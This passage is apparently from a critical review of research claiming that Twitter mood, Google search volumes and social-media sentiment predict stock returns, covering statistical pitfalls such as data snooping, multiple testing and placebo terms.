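| Alert | 0.952 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Sure | 0.648 | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.381 |
| Vital | 0.120 | 0.369 | 0.418 | 0.475 | 0.553 | 0.682 | 0.713 |
| Kind | 0.848 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
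| Happy | 0.388 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 0.173 | 0.081 | 0.150 |

Only Calm has any p-values below 0.05. The study's text reports this for lags of two to six days, but the p-value at six days is 0.065. The four significant results are not separate findings, because the test with five lags includes the lags in the tests with two, three and four.

Bollen and colleagues did not adjust for having tested seven moods. If the moods were independent of one another and unrelated to the Dow, at least one would have a p-value of 0.013 or lower at a given lag about 9% of the time. Choosing the best lag as well makes a chance result more likely.

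The p-values for Alert and Kind are oddly high. From two lags onwards they are all above 0.97, so these moods improved the fit less than nearly any column of random numbers would. One possible explanation is that the F test assumes steady volatility, and volatility in 2008 was far from steady. Four of the ten largest point moves in the Dow's history up to then fell within the test period, according to Lachanski and Pav. Under these conditions, p-values are too high for a mood series that varies most in the quiet months and too low for one that varies most in the turbulent months. The same problem could have made Calm look significant.

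It is also unclear which days the tests cover. There were 174 trading days between 28 February and 3 November, but according to a footnote, the Dow series has 64. That matches the number from 1 August to 30 October, a shorter period for which Bollen and colleagues report a stronger result (p = 0.009 at three lags). The centred window described earlier may also have affected the tests, although such a leak should appear at a one-day lag as well as a two-day lag.

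Calm had no detectable effect at a one-day lag, while earlier research on mood and news found that prices react almost at once. Lachanski and Pav conclude that neither investor sentiment nor the slow spread of information explains this timing.

### Eight networks and fifteen days

Bollen and colleagues thought the relationship between mood and prices was probably not linear, so they also trained a self-organizing fuzzy neural network, which adds neurons as it learns. It forecast the Dow's level from the previous three days of the index, with or without three days of mood scores. They trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December.

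| Inputs besides the Dow | MAPE | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| None (the benchmark) | 1.94% | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |
| OpinionFinder | 1.95% | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |
| Calm | 1.83% | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Calm and Alert | 2.03% | 9 of 15 (60.0%) |
| Calm and Sure | 2.13% | 7 of 15 (46.7%) |
| Calm and Vital | 2.05% | 9 of 15 (60.0%) |
| Calm and Kind | 1.85% | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |
| Calm and Happy | 1.79% | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |

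The 87.6% in the abstract is a slip, since 13 of 15 is 86.7%. Bollen and colleagues corrected the abstract in the journal version but left 87.6% in the text. The abstract also reports that MAPE fell by more than 6%. Based on the rounded figures in the table, it fell by 5.7% with Calm alone and by 7.7% with Calm and Happy together.

The researchers chose Calm using data that ended before the test began, which counts in the study's favour. The journal version also states that the networks used raw mood scores, which avoids the centred window. In a 2011 critique, Volodymyr Kuleshov objected that scaling all inputs to between 0 and 1 before training uses information from later dates. This did no harm for the Dow itself, because its highest and lowest closes in the data both came before December.

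On average, the seven networks with mood data were no better than the one without. They averaged a MAPE of 1.95% and 10.3 correct directions, against 1.94% and 11 for the benchmark. Adding Alert, Sure or Vital to Calm made the forecasts worse than using no mood data. Useless inputs would produce the same pattern, with some networks a little better than the benchmark by luck and others a little worse.

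Adding Happy to Calm did not significantly improve a linear regression (p = 0.66), but it lowered the neural network's error, which Bollen and colleagues take as confirmation of a nonlinear relationship. Lachanski and Pav reply that the comparison is unfair, because the regression forecasts changes in the Dow and the network forecasts its level. With Happy added, the network also predicted the Dow's direction correctly one fewer time, as might happen if the Happy series were noise.

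### Could it have been chance?

Bollen and colleagues argued that neither chance nor a favourable choice of dates was likely to explain why they had predicted the direction of the Dow correctly on 13 of 15 days. They put the probability of guessing exactly 13 of 15 directions at 0.32%. To allow for a lucky choice of period, they estimated that their data contained 10.9 periods of 20 days and calculated the probability of such a result in at least one of them as 1 − (1 − 0.0032)^10.9 = 3.4%.

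Small corrections weaken this argument. The chance of 13 or more correct predictions is 0.37%, and the test lasted 15 trading days, not 20. Their data contain 207 trading days, or 13.8 periods of 15 days, which raises the result from 3.4% to 5.0%. They also tested eight networks. If the networks were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well in at least one of 10.9 periods would be about 28%. The networks share most of their inputs, so the true figure is lower, but it is well above 3.4%.

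The more serious problem is that "Twitter mood predicts the stock market" compares its network with a coin rather than with the same network without mood data. The network without mood data already got 11 of 15 days right, which a coin would match or beat only 5.9% of the time, and adding the Calm mood score raised the total to 13. In the best case for Calm, the two networks differed on only two days and the one with Calm was right on both, which gives p = 0.25 in a one-sided paired sign test. If they differed on four days and the network with Calm was right on three, p is 0.31.

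If Calm had no effect and both networks had a true accuracy of 73.3%, a network would still get at least 13 of 15 days right 19% of the time.

### What the Dow did in those three weeks

Bollen and colleagues did not report a no-change forecast, so the table below gives one calculated from the Dow's closing values. The last column shows the results of forecasting that each day's move will be in the opposite direction to the previous day's.

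| December 2008 | Close | Change | Error of no-change forecast | Opposite rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,149.09 | −679.95 | 8.34% | yes |
| 2 | 8,419.09 | +270.00 | 3.21% | yes |
| 3 | 8,591.69 | +172.60 | 2.01% | no |
| 4 | 8,376.24 | −215.45 | 2.57% | yes |
| 5 | 8,635.42 | +259.18 | 3.00% | yes |
| 8 | 8,934.18 | +298.76 | 3.34% | no |
| 9 | 8,691.33 | −242.85 | 2.79% | yes |
| 10 | 8,761.42 | +70.09 | 0.80% | yes |
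| 11 | 8,565.09 | −196.33 | 2.29% | yes |
| 12 | 8,629.68 | +64.59 | 0.75% | yes |
| 15 | 8,564.53 | −65.15 | 0.76% | yes |
| 16 | 8,924.14 | +359.61 | 4.03% | yes |
| 17 | 8,824.34 | −99.80 | 1.13% | yes |
| 18 | 8,604.99 | −219.35 | 2.55% | no |
| 19 | 8,579.11 | −25.88 | 0.30% | no |

The no-change forecast has a MAPE of 2.53%. The network beat it both without mood data (1.94%) and with Calm (1.83%). Of the 0.70 percentage point improvement, 0.59 came from the Dow's own past and 0.11 from Calm.

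Past prices don't usually help this much, but the Dow was zigzagging. Predicting the opposite of the previous day's direction gets 11 of 15 directions right, the same as the benchmark network. A forecast that 30% of each day's move would reverse the next day has a MAPE of 2.16%. The 30% was chosen with hindsight, but a network trained on the turbulent autumn of 2008 may have learned to predict reversals. Reversals are usually weaker (the S&P 500's one-day autocorrelation of −0.10 corresponds to a reversal of only about 10%), so the benchmark would probably be less accurate in an ordinary month.

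The 0.11-percentage-point gain from Calm is also small. Over 15 days it adds up to 1.65 percentage points, which a single better forecast could account for. On 1 December, for example, when the Dow fell by 680 points, Calm could have produced the whole gain by lowering the forecast by about 134 points.

Bollen and colleagues chose the test weeks on the grounds that the Dow had stabilized and no unusual events took place. Lachanski and Pav accept this description, but it does not match the prices. The average daily move was about 2.5%, and the test opened with a 7.7% fall on the day the National Bureau of Economic Research declared the US in recession. The weeks were calmer than October but still part of the crisis, so the test provides little evidence about normal markets.

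### A replication with purchased tweets

Lachanski and Pav bought from Twitter all the tweets from 2007 and 2008 that contained the same self-descriptive phrases and no web links. Their series has 10.67 million tweets and starts on 19 July 2007, because some earlier days had no usable tweets. They read 3,000 of the tweets by hand and found nothing related to the value of a share, so if the tweets did predict the market, it would have to be through mood.

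They scored the tweets with a standard software package and with a count of calm and anxious words, as described earlier. They preferred the word count because its chart looked more like the published Calm series. The table compares the p-values from the word count with the original ones.

| Lags | Calm, Bollen and colleagues | Word count, same months of 2008 | Word count, from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
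| 1 day | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 days | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 days | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 days | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 days | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In the original months, the word count has some relationship with the Dow, but only the test with five lags is significant at the 5% level. Over the longer period, no test is. Results from the standard software were even weaker. These figures overstate the evidence for mood, because for each test Lachanski and Pav reported the lowest p-value from their three treatments of weekends.

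The best model's coefficients are hard to interpret as an effect of mood because their signs alternate from one lag to the next and the model's significance comes from mood three and five days earlier. In the 2008 months the Dow also helped to predict the word count (p between 0.016 and 0.043 at two to five lags), but only when the researchers dropped the weekend tweets. Calm may therefore have been partly a response to the market.

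Bollen and colleagues gave no reason for leaving out the tweets from before 28 February 2008. Lachanski and Pav think the result is consistent with data snooping, in which researchers find a period that works and report only that one. But Twitter was tiny in 2007, so mood scores from those months are noisy, and including them in a regression could hide a real effect. The longer sample is evidence that the relationship is fragile, but not that anyone chose the period to produce it.

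### The forty-day test

The out-of-sample test is more informative. Lachanski and Pav fitted their models on data up to 3 November 2008 and forecast the Dow's change on each of the 40 trading days from 4 November to 31 December. They used a linear model and a nonlinear one, projection pursuit regression, which fits smooth curves to weighted combinations of the inputs. Each model used the previous five days of changes in the Dow, either alone or with five days of mood data.

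| Model and start of training data | Typical error without mood (points) | With mood | Direction right without mood | With mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, July 2007 | 273.5 | 272.7 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Nonlinear, July 2007 | 331.1 | 295.7 | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Linear, February 2008 | 273.3 | 264.3 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Nonlinear, February 2008 | 440.5 | 335.5 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

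The typical error here is the root mean squared error. In four comparisons, adding mood data changed the number of days whose direction was predicted correctly by +1, −4, 0 and +2. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the model that predicted direction most accurately used no mood data.

The errors are slightly more favourable to mood, because adding it reduced them in all four comparisons. But forecasting no change every day would have given an error of about 286 points, judging by the average and standard deviation that Lachanski and Pav report for those 40 days. Both nonlinear models did worse than that even with mood. The best result for mood came from the linear model trained on the same months as the original study, where it cut the error by 3.3%. All four comparisons use the same 40 days, so they are not independent tests.

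Forty days are enough to detect a forecaster who is right 86.7% of the time, who should get about 35 of them right, but too few to detect one who is right 55% of the time. The replication therefore makes it very unlikely that a mood series of this kind predicts the Dow as well as the original study reported, but it does not rule out a small effect.

The main weakness of Lachanski and Pav's study is that its word count is not the original Calm series. They matched the two by eye, and two series can share the same peaks and still differ on most days. About a tenth of the original tweets had also disappeared, although those are unlikely to be the ones that predicted the market. They had no tweets from after 2008, so they could not compare a recession with normal times. That comparison matters because García (2013) found that the tone of *New York Times* columns predicted the stock market mostly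 in recessions.

Lachanski and Pav suspect that the original algorithm fitted noise. There are many ways to build a mood score from 964 weighted terms, and Bollen and Mao had said that the tool went through many versions. Nobody can test this suspicion without the algorithm. Lachanski and Pav wrote to Bollen and colleagues repeatedly from 2012 and report that they never received a meaningful response.

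### The Twitter hedge fund

Derwent Capital Markets, a small London firm, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and set out to trade on the method. Its founder, Paul Hawtin, told Opalesque that the method had predicted the Dow's daily direction with 80–90% accuracy in a six-month trial. The fund opened in May 2011 after two postponements. Burroughes (2011), in *Social Media Revolution Rolls On*, reported that it had $100 million, by the firm's own account, and used a model that analyzed "calm" words on Twitter. Adweek's *Dabble In The Stock Market?* gives a much smaller sum, £25 million.

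The fund traded for one month. According to TNW's *That Twitter-based hedge fund?* (2012), which cites the *Financial Times*, it returned 1.86% in its sterling shares, more than the market and the average hedge fund, and the firm then "quietly liquidated" it. Hawtin blamed the market turmoil of August 2011 and told Institutional Investor that investors had become "completely risk-averse". One of the largest investors also preferred to sell the signals to private traders, according to *‘Twitter’ hedge fund shuts down after a month*. Derwent turned to a trading platform for the public, which also failed. Lachanski and Pav report that its assets sold for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million.

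A single month of returns is weak evidence about whether the method worked, though critics often cite the closure as proof that it did not. With the Dow's usual daily volatility of 0.65%, a fund that bet everything on a coin toss each day would earn 1.86% or more in about a quarter of months. At the original study's accuracy of 86.7%, a trader would make about 0.38% a day before costs, or 8% a month. Pav simulated such a trader and found a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, of more than eight. No published market-timing strategy comes close. If the firm had really been right 80–90% of the time in its trial, it is hard to see why it would have stopped trading after a month, whatever its investors thought.

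### Other measures of public mood

Gilbert and Karahalios (2010), in *Widespread Worry and the Stock Market*, measured anxiety in LiveJournal blog posts and found that rises in anxiety came before lower returns on the S&P 500. This agrees with the Calm result, which appeared at about the same time, but the posts also date from 2008, when bad economic news worried people and pushed prices down.

In *Predicting Stock Market Indicators Through Twitter*, Zhang, Fuehres and Gloor (2011) sampled about 1% of all tweets over six months and counted words for hope, fear and other emotions. The share of emotional tweets correlated negatively with the Dow, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500, and positively with the VIX. The correlations had the same sign for hope as for fear, so the share seems to measure how unsettled people were rather than whether they felt good or bad. Over six months, gradual drift in both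 tweets and prices can produce correlations like these even if the tweets don't help forecast the next day's change. Lachanski and Pav note that the study did not claim to predict the daily direction of the Dow.

Lachanski and Pav are less critical of Karabulut (2013), who used Facebook's index of national happiness to predict the next day's market return. Karabulut used a single measure built by someone else, so he had far fewer opportunities to pick the version that worked. Lachanski and Pav remain sceptical of the finding.

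Several groups tried to reproduce the 2010 accuracy on later data and failed, as Kuleshov reported in 2011. Lachanski and Pav later rebuilt the mood measure and found that it also failed in November and December 2008, almost two years before the study appeared. Traders who had read the study and competed the effect away could explain the failures on later data, but not the one in 2008.

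## Trading rules built on search terms, and how many terms were tried

Bollen and colleagues had seven mood series to choose from. Researchers who use Google searches have far more choice, because anyone can download the search history of almost any word. The best-known trading rule of this kind came from a test of 98 search terms, and much of the debate about it concerns how well the best of 98 useless terms would have done by chance.

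### The rule, week by week

Preis, Moat and Stanley (2013), in *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets*, based a trading rule on the idea that worried investors look for information before they sell. The rule sells the Dow when searches for a term rise above their recent average and buys it when they fall below that average.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, write this as a formula. Let v(t) be the search volume index in week t and v̄(t−1) its average over the previous k weeks. The surprise is

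δ(t) = v(t) − v̄(t−1)

and the position for the following week is −1 (short) if δ(t) is positive and +1 (long) if it is negative. A trader with a short position has borrowed the index and sold it, and gains if it is cheaper to buy back.

In *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, Zhong and Raghib (2019) describe a trader who opens a position at the close of the first trading day of the next week and closes it a week later. A long position multiplies the portfolio's value by the new price divided by the old one, and a short position multiplies it by the old price divided by the new one.

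This invented example uses k = 3, a $100 portfolio, and searches of 40, 42 and 44 in the first three weeks.

| Week | Searches | Average of previous three weeks | Action next Monday | Dow that Monday | Dow a week later | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 42.0 | sell | 10,000 | 9,700 | $103.09 |
| 5 | 47 | 45.3 | sell | 9,700 | 9,800 | $102.04 |
| 6 | 45 | 47.0 | buy | 9,800 | 10,000 | $104.12 |
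| 7 | 43 | 47.3 | buy | 10,000 | 9,900 | $103.08 |

The rule earns 3.1%, while holding the Dow throughout loses 1%. The rule is right in only two of the four weeks, but one of them is the week of the large fall.

The formula slightly overstates returns in weeks when the strategy is short. A trader who sells $100 of the Dow at 10,000 and buys it back at 9,700 makes $3.00, but the formula gives $3.09. The excess is roughly the square of the week's return, and it accumulates because it is positive whether the market rises or falls.

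### What "debt" earned

The 98 search terms included "revenue", "unemployment", "credit" and "nasdaq", and the data ran from 2004 to 2011, according to Warwick Business School, where Preis worked. Trading on "debt", the best term, returned up to 326%. Maclean's reports a 16% return from buying and holding the index. Over the seven years, these returns are equivalent to about 22% and 2% a year.

Some of the other successful words are harder to explain. "Restaurant" did well too, and so did "color".

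In *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016), two of the original researchers suggest an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal missed gain. On this account, investors most dread selling at a disappointing price, so they do the most research before it, which would explain why searches rise before the market falls. The explanation is reasonable for "debt", but it would have been equally reasonable for "mortgage" or "inflation" if either had ranked first.

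### Color, Moon Patrol and bone cancer

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed judge the terms by their t-statistics:

t = (μ/σ) × √N

where μ is the average return of the rule, σ the standard deviation of its returns and N the number of returns. If a rule has no edge, t behaves like a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. "Debt" has a t-statistic of 2.3. "Color" has 2.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from it, but only "debt" attracted comment.

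They then ran a similar rule on terms unrelated to finance: 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, all known before 2004. They used a ten-week average and traded SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from Monday's close to Friday's. The table gives the best and worst terms from each set, because a researcher could make the worst terms profitable by reversing the rule.

| Set of terms | Best t-statistics | Worst t-statistic |
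|---|---|---|
| The terms of Preis and colleagues | Nasdaq 2.0, investment 2.0, bonds 1.9 | labor −1.5 |
| Illnesses | bone cancer 2.4, gout 2.2, alopecia 2.2 | multiple sclerosis −2.1 |
| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500 2.4, Alfa Romeo Spider 1.7, Iso Grifo 1.7 | Chevrolet Impala −1.9, Triumph 2000 −1.9 |
| Arcade games | Moon Patrol 2.7, Crystal Castles 2.4, Street Fighter 2.3 | Moon Buggy −2.1 |

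"Debt" no longer ranks among the top three financial terms when the rule trades SPY on slightly different days. SPY tracks the S&P 500, which moves so closely with the Dow that a real effect should have persisted after the switch from the Dow to SPY.

"Moon Patrol", the name of an arcade game, also looks more robust than "debt". When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied the length of the average from 2 to 30 weeks, the t-statistic for "debt" was usually between 1 and 2, while the one for "Moon Patrol" was higher and steadier. A researcher who chose between the two terms by their robustness to the settings would therefore have chosen "Moon Patrol".

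### The best of 98 useless terms

The chance that one useless term has a t-statistic above 2.3 is 1.07%. If 98 useless terms are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them gets there is

1 − (1 − 0.0107)⁹⁸ ≈ 65%

If none of the 98 terms had predictive value, about one would pass 2.3 standard deviations on average. The best would pass 2.45 half of the time, so "debt" did slightly worse than the best term typically would by chance. A researcher willing to reverse the rule for terms with large negative values would have an 88% chance of finding at least one beyond 2.3 in either direction.

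"Moon Patrol" is no more impressive, because it was the best of 400 terms. The chance that at least one of 400 useless terms exceeds 2.7 is about 75%.

The independence assumption overstates the problem, because searches for "stocks" and "stock market" rise together. If the 98 terms varied only as much as 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one would exceed 2.3 would drop to 19%, still far above the 1% that a reader would assign to "debt" alone. Trying several averaging lengths for each term raises the chance again.

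It is fairer to judge the 2013 study on all its terms than on the best one alone. Moat and colleagues report that the more financial a word was, the more closely it was related to later market moves. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also accept that the financial terms' t-statistics tend to be positive, and suggest that the rule may be picking up some weak information. But all 98 rules traded the same index in the same weeks. If most financial searches jumped in the autumn of 2008, dozens of rules were short in the same crash, and their agreement is little more evidence than a single observation.

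The same group's work on Wikipedia has a better control. From December 2007 to April 2012, rises in views of the pages about the 30 Dow companies tended to come before falls in the index, but rises in views of pages about actors and filmmakers did not. This makes it less likely that any page with growing traffic would have worked. Edits to the company pages didn't help predict the index. The period again includes the crash.

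### Words chosen with hindsight

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed object that the word list contains information from the future. They write that the keywords came from editions of the *Financial Times* from August 2004 to June 2011, so that words from 2011 newspapers were used to trade the market of 2004. Moat and colleagues write instead that the researchers compared how often each word appeared in the *Financial Times* and on the web to rank the words by financial relevance. By that account, the later newspapers affected the ranking but not the list.

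Hindsight can also enter through the choice of search terms. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014) point out that Preis and colleagues found search terms with Google Sets, a service that suggested words related to a given word. For "finance", one of its suggestions was "debt". In 2014, nobody could check whether the service would have suggested "debt" in 2004, before a debt crisis made the word common on the web.

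The original study also had no out-of-sample period. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed concede that Preis and colleagues wanted to show that searches and prices are related, and were probably not proposing a trading system. But the 326% return was measured only on the data used to pick the best search term.

### Costs and later years

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed assume that each trade costs 0.02% of its value. The rule trades twice a week, so 832 trades over eight years leave the final portfolio about 15% smaller. For "debt", that reduces the final value from $426 to $361 and the gain from 326% to 261%, a fifth less profit. Ordinary terms lose a larger share of their profit. A term that gained 20% before costs would gain less than 2% after them. A trader who leaves the position alone when the signal has not changed would pay less, but the 0.02% does not include the fee for borrowing shares to sell.

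A test that averaged the rule over all the financial terms and every length from 1 to 100 weeks, so that no settings had to be chosen, gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.12 and a t-statistic of 0.37 after costs. The gains stopped in 2011, about when the original data end.

Zhong and Raghib tested the "debt" rule from January 2008 to March 2017, along with two strategies based on searches for companies and a new one of their own. To see how well luck alone could do, they replaced each strategy's decisions with random ones 10,000 times.

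| Strategy | Total return | Average week | Chance that random decisions do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold the Dow | 61% | 0.13% | n/a |
| "Debt" rule | 95% | 0.17% | 12% |
| Company names (Heiberger, 2015) | 81% | 0.14% | 12% |
| Company ticker symbols (Kristoufek, 2013) | 96% | 0.19% | 25% |
| Terms chosen afresh each week | 499% | 0.41% | 0.09% |

The "debt" rule earned its return mostly between late 2008 and mid-2010, and was flat after 2012. Its lead over buying and holding is also smaller than it looks. If the rule was short in half of the 481 weeks, the way short positions were recorded inflated the final portfolio by about 17%, and the return without that is about 67%. Trading costs at Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed's rate would reduce it to under 40%. The figures also leave out dividends, which at roughly 2.5% a year would have brought the buy-and-hold return to about 100%.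 A trader who is short half of the time would gain little from dividends, because they pay out about as much as they receive.

In the last strategy, Zhong and Raghib each week used Google Correlate, a service that listed the searches most correlated with a given series, to find up to 100 terms that had recently moved with the Dow. They selected some of these, fitted a regression and forecast the index. This method tries far more than 98 terms, but that is not a problem in itself, because the terms are chosen without data from the week being forecast.

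Zhong and Raghib tuned the model's settings on an early part of the nine years and included that part in the 499% return. Allowing for costs and the treatment of short weeks would reduce the return to something over 300%, which is still large. Part of the return came from selling before market slumps in 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2015. Google Correlate's data ended in March 2017, so nobody can check whether the method would have kept working.

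### Where search data did hold some information

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed reach a more favourable conclusion about search data than readers often take from their title. They tested the financial terms and the three unrelated sets in a professional backtesting system that learns the relationship between searches and returns instead of assuming that a rise in searches predicts falling prices. None of the four sets predicted the index well enough to be useful. With other keywords matched to suitable assets, the same system earned fairly steady profits after costs, with long and short positions that roughly offset each other. Its returns were unimpressive compared with those of SPY, and for details they refer readers to an internal report of Encelade Capital, a firm with which Challet was affiliated.

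Their 2014 paper addressed a better question, whether searches predict more than past prices do. They forecast S&P 100 shares using searches for company names and tickers, past returns, or both. Trading many shares helps because a small edge on each can be detected sooner than the same edge on one index.

| Inputs | Average weekly return after costs | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 0.183% | 2.93 |
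| Past returns | 0.169% | 2.72 |
| Both | 0.171% | 2.73 |

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed found no significant difference between searches and past returns as inputs to a trading system (p = 0.72), and combining them added nothing. One explanation is that searches mostly reflect what prices have just done. Another, which they raise, is that the system learned to follow the market's trend and would have done so with any input. They therefore reduced each input to whether it was above or below its recent median. Past returns then did better than searches, but other learning methods gave the opposite result. When they required the system to hold positions for exactly one week, as the "debt" rule does, it performed poorly even without trading costs.

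Searches for companies do not seem to forecast the market as a whole. In *Collective Attention and Stock Prices*, Heiberger regressed the next period's market movement on the VIX and the average change in searches for large companies, and the searches had no significant effect (p = 0.32). The R-squared stayed between 0.358 and 0.361 whichever industry's searches were included, so the VIX accounted for nearly all of the variation the regression explained.

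### Correcting for the number of terms tried

Data snooping is hard to avoid in finance because researchers all reuse the market's only history. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares it to a swindle. The swindler sends a newsletter to 8,000 people, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. The next week, the swindler writes only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them again. After five weeks, 250 people have seen five correct forecasts in a row and may be willing to pay for the sixth.

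**Placebo terms.** The researcher collects words with no plausible link to the market, runs them through exactly the same procedure, and compares the winners. The words have to predate the test, and there should be many more of them than real terms. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed's 400 unrelated words are enough for a rough calculation. At least seven of them had a t-statistic above 2.0, the best value for any financial term under the same rule. If we drew 98 of the 400 at random, the chance of getting at least one of those seven would be

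1 − C(393, 98) / C(400, 98) ≈ 86%

The financial terms therefore did no better than a random handful of terms for diseases, cars and games. A placebo test keeps the features of search data that a formula would miss, such as the long-term decline in many words' share of searches.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of terms tried. For "debt" this gives 98 × 0.0107, which is more than 1, so the corrected p-value provides no evidence of an effect. To pass at the 5% level, the best of 98 terms needs a t-statistic of about 3.3. The correction requires only the p-values and is valid however the terms are related, but it is too strict if many of them are near-duplicates.

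**White's Reality Check.** The test uses the actual relationships among the terms, and its null hypothesis is that even the best rule is no better than the benchmark. For a trading rule the benchmark can be buying and holding. The steps are:

1. For each rule and each week, calculate the rule's log return minus the benchmark's.
2. Average these differences for each rule, multiply by √n, where n is the number of weeks, and keep the largest result. Call it V.
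3. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive weeks at random from the real one, with replacement. The same weeks apply to every rule, which preserves the links between similar terms, and the blocks preserve the links between neighbouring weeks.
4. In the artificial history, calculate each rule's average again and subtract its average from the real history. The subtraction removes any real edge, so what remains is luck.
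5. Multiply by √n and keep the largest value, as in step 2.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest value is at least V.

Suppose three rules have average weekly returns of 0.30%, 0.10% and −0.20% relative to the benchmark over 100 weeks, so V is 10 × 0.30 = 3.0. In one artificial history, the averages are 0.15%, 0.35% and −0.05%. Subtracting each rule's original average leaves −0.15%, 0.25% and 0.15%, so the largest value is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, below 3.0. If 140 of 1,000 artificial histories reach 3.0, the p-value is 0.14, even if the best rule looked significant when tested alone.

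For the test to be reliable, it must include the weekly returns of every term and setting the researcher tried, including those dropped early. Ideally, it would also include those that other researchers tried on the same data, though White notes that this requires having their return series.

Adding terrible rules to the list can also keep a test from detecting a good one. *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (Hansen, 2005) reduces this problem by giving rules that are clearly worse than the benchmark less influence on the p-value. Stepwise versions keep looking for other rules that beat the benchmark after finding the first.

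A rule that passes the test may still fail on later data. Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the Reality Check to 100 years of daily Dow data in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. They started with 26 rules based on past prices, for which an earlier study had reported good results, and expanded the set to thousands. The best rule's advantage in the original sample held up after correcting for the number of rules tried, but it did not continue over the following ten years.

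### FEARS: worry today, recovery within days

The stronger evidence on returns comes from studies that restricted how search terms could be chosen. Da, Engelberg and Gao (2015), in *The Sum of All FEARS*, started with economic words from dictionaries made for text analysis, added the related searches that Google suggested, and ended up with 118 usable terms. Every six months they picked the 30 terms whose daily changes had been most negatively related to market returns up to that date. The average change in those 30 is the FEARS index (Financial and Economic Attitudes Revealed by Search). Typical terms are "recession" and "bankruptcy".

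The selection never uses later returns, and averaging 30 terms cancels much of the sampling noise in each. Between 2004 and 2011, the market tended to fall on days when FEARS jumped and to recover over the next couple of days, as the mood account predicts. The recovery is more informative than the fall. The researchers selected terms for their link with same-day falls, so it is no surprise if that link continues, but nothing in the selection favoured a later recovery. The regressions also control for recent returns, which matters because the market tends to bounce back a little after any fall.

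The FEARS pattern seems to conflict with the "debt" rule. If worried searches come with a fall that soon reverses, a trader who sells the Dow after a week of worried searches risks selling just before the recovery. Both findings could be true, since FEARS concerns days and the "debt" rule concerns weeks, and "debt" is only one word. But together they don't support a simple claim that more worry today means lower prices next week.

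### "Stock" in four countries

Perlin, Caldeira and colleagues (2017), in *Can We Predict the Financial Markets Based on Google's Search Queries?*, related searches for finance words to returns, volatility and volume in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2005 to 2013. They took candidate words from an online financial dictionary and kept the 15 that were most common in four finance textbooks, which is less prone to hindsight than asking which words mattered recently. The clearest result was for "stock". After searches that included the word rose, the index tended to fall and volatility to rise over the next week.

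Their placebo set was far larger than Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed's. It had 14,639 random words, according to LeCompte's review of a 2014 draft, *Google Search Activity Predicts Stock Market Returns?*, and the comparison supported the view that "stock" has predictive power. Before costs, a rule that switched between long and short positions based on searches for "stock" beat buying and holding in all four countries.

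The results from the four countries are less independent than they seem, because their markets crashed together. Perlin and colleagues report that the rule did best around the 2009 crisis. LeCompte reports that it beat the index during a few short slumps and was otherwise ineffective.

Buying and holding is also an easy benchmark to beat during a slump. If the market falls by 40%, a trader who flips a coin each week to go long or short has an average return near zero, which beats the index by a wide margin without skill. The fair comparison is with random rules that are short as often as the rule being tested. LeCompte also suspects that the researchers may have tuned the search level at which the rule switches between long and short. The result for "stock" deserves more weight than the one for "debt", mainly because its placebo set is larger, but nearly all the practical value of the "stock"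 result comes from one episode.

### Tests on recent market returns

In *GIFfluence*, Gu, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2025) measured sentiment from GIFs, the short looping animations in StockTwits posts. Users can label a post bullish or bearish. For example, a rocket GIF that appears in 100 posts, 40 labelled bullish and 10 bearish, scores (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30. A day's sentiment is the average score of all GIFs posted that day, weighted by how often each appears. Each score uses only labels from posts up to that date, to avoid look-ahead bias.

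From September 2020 to October 2024, a rise of one standard deviation in GIF sentiment was associated with an S&P 500 return 0.27 percentage points higher on the same day and 1.27 points lower over the following month. Gu and colleagues suggest that the later fall is larger than the initial rise because high readings partly reflect overpricing that had already built up. The result held after they controlled for five other measures of sentiment, including one based on the text of posts. Text sentiment was also associated with higher returns on the same day, but not with a reversal over the next month.

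A monthly effect of 1.27 points is surprisingly large. If the standard deviation of monthly returns was about 5%, GIF sentiment accounted for about 6% of their variation. The sample has about 1,000 trading days but only 50 months. Over 50 independent months, an effect of this size has a t-statistic of about 1.8. Daily data can add some precision, but much less than 1,000 independent observations would, because consecutive one-month returns share nearly all of their days. The estimates come from regressions over the whole period, which includes the 2021 boom and the 2022 fall. Gu and colleagues mention that an index built from the text of Twitter, Seeking Alpha and StockTwits posts also predicts lower returns over the next month, which makes the direction of the effect more believable than its size.

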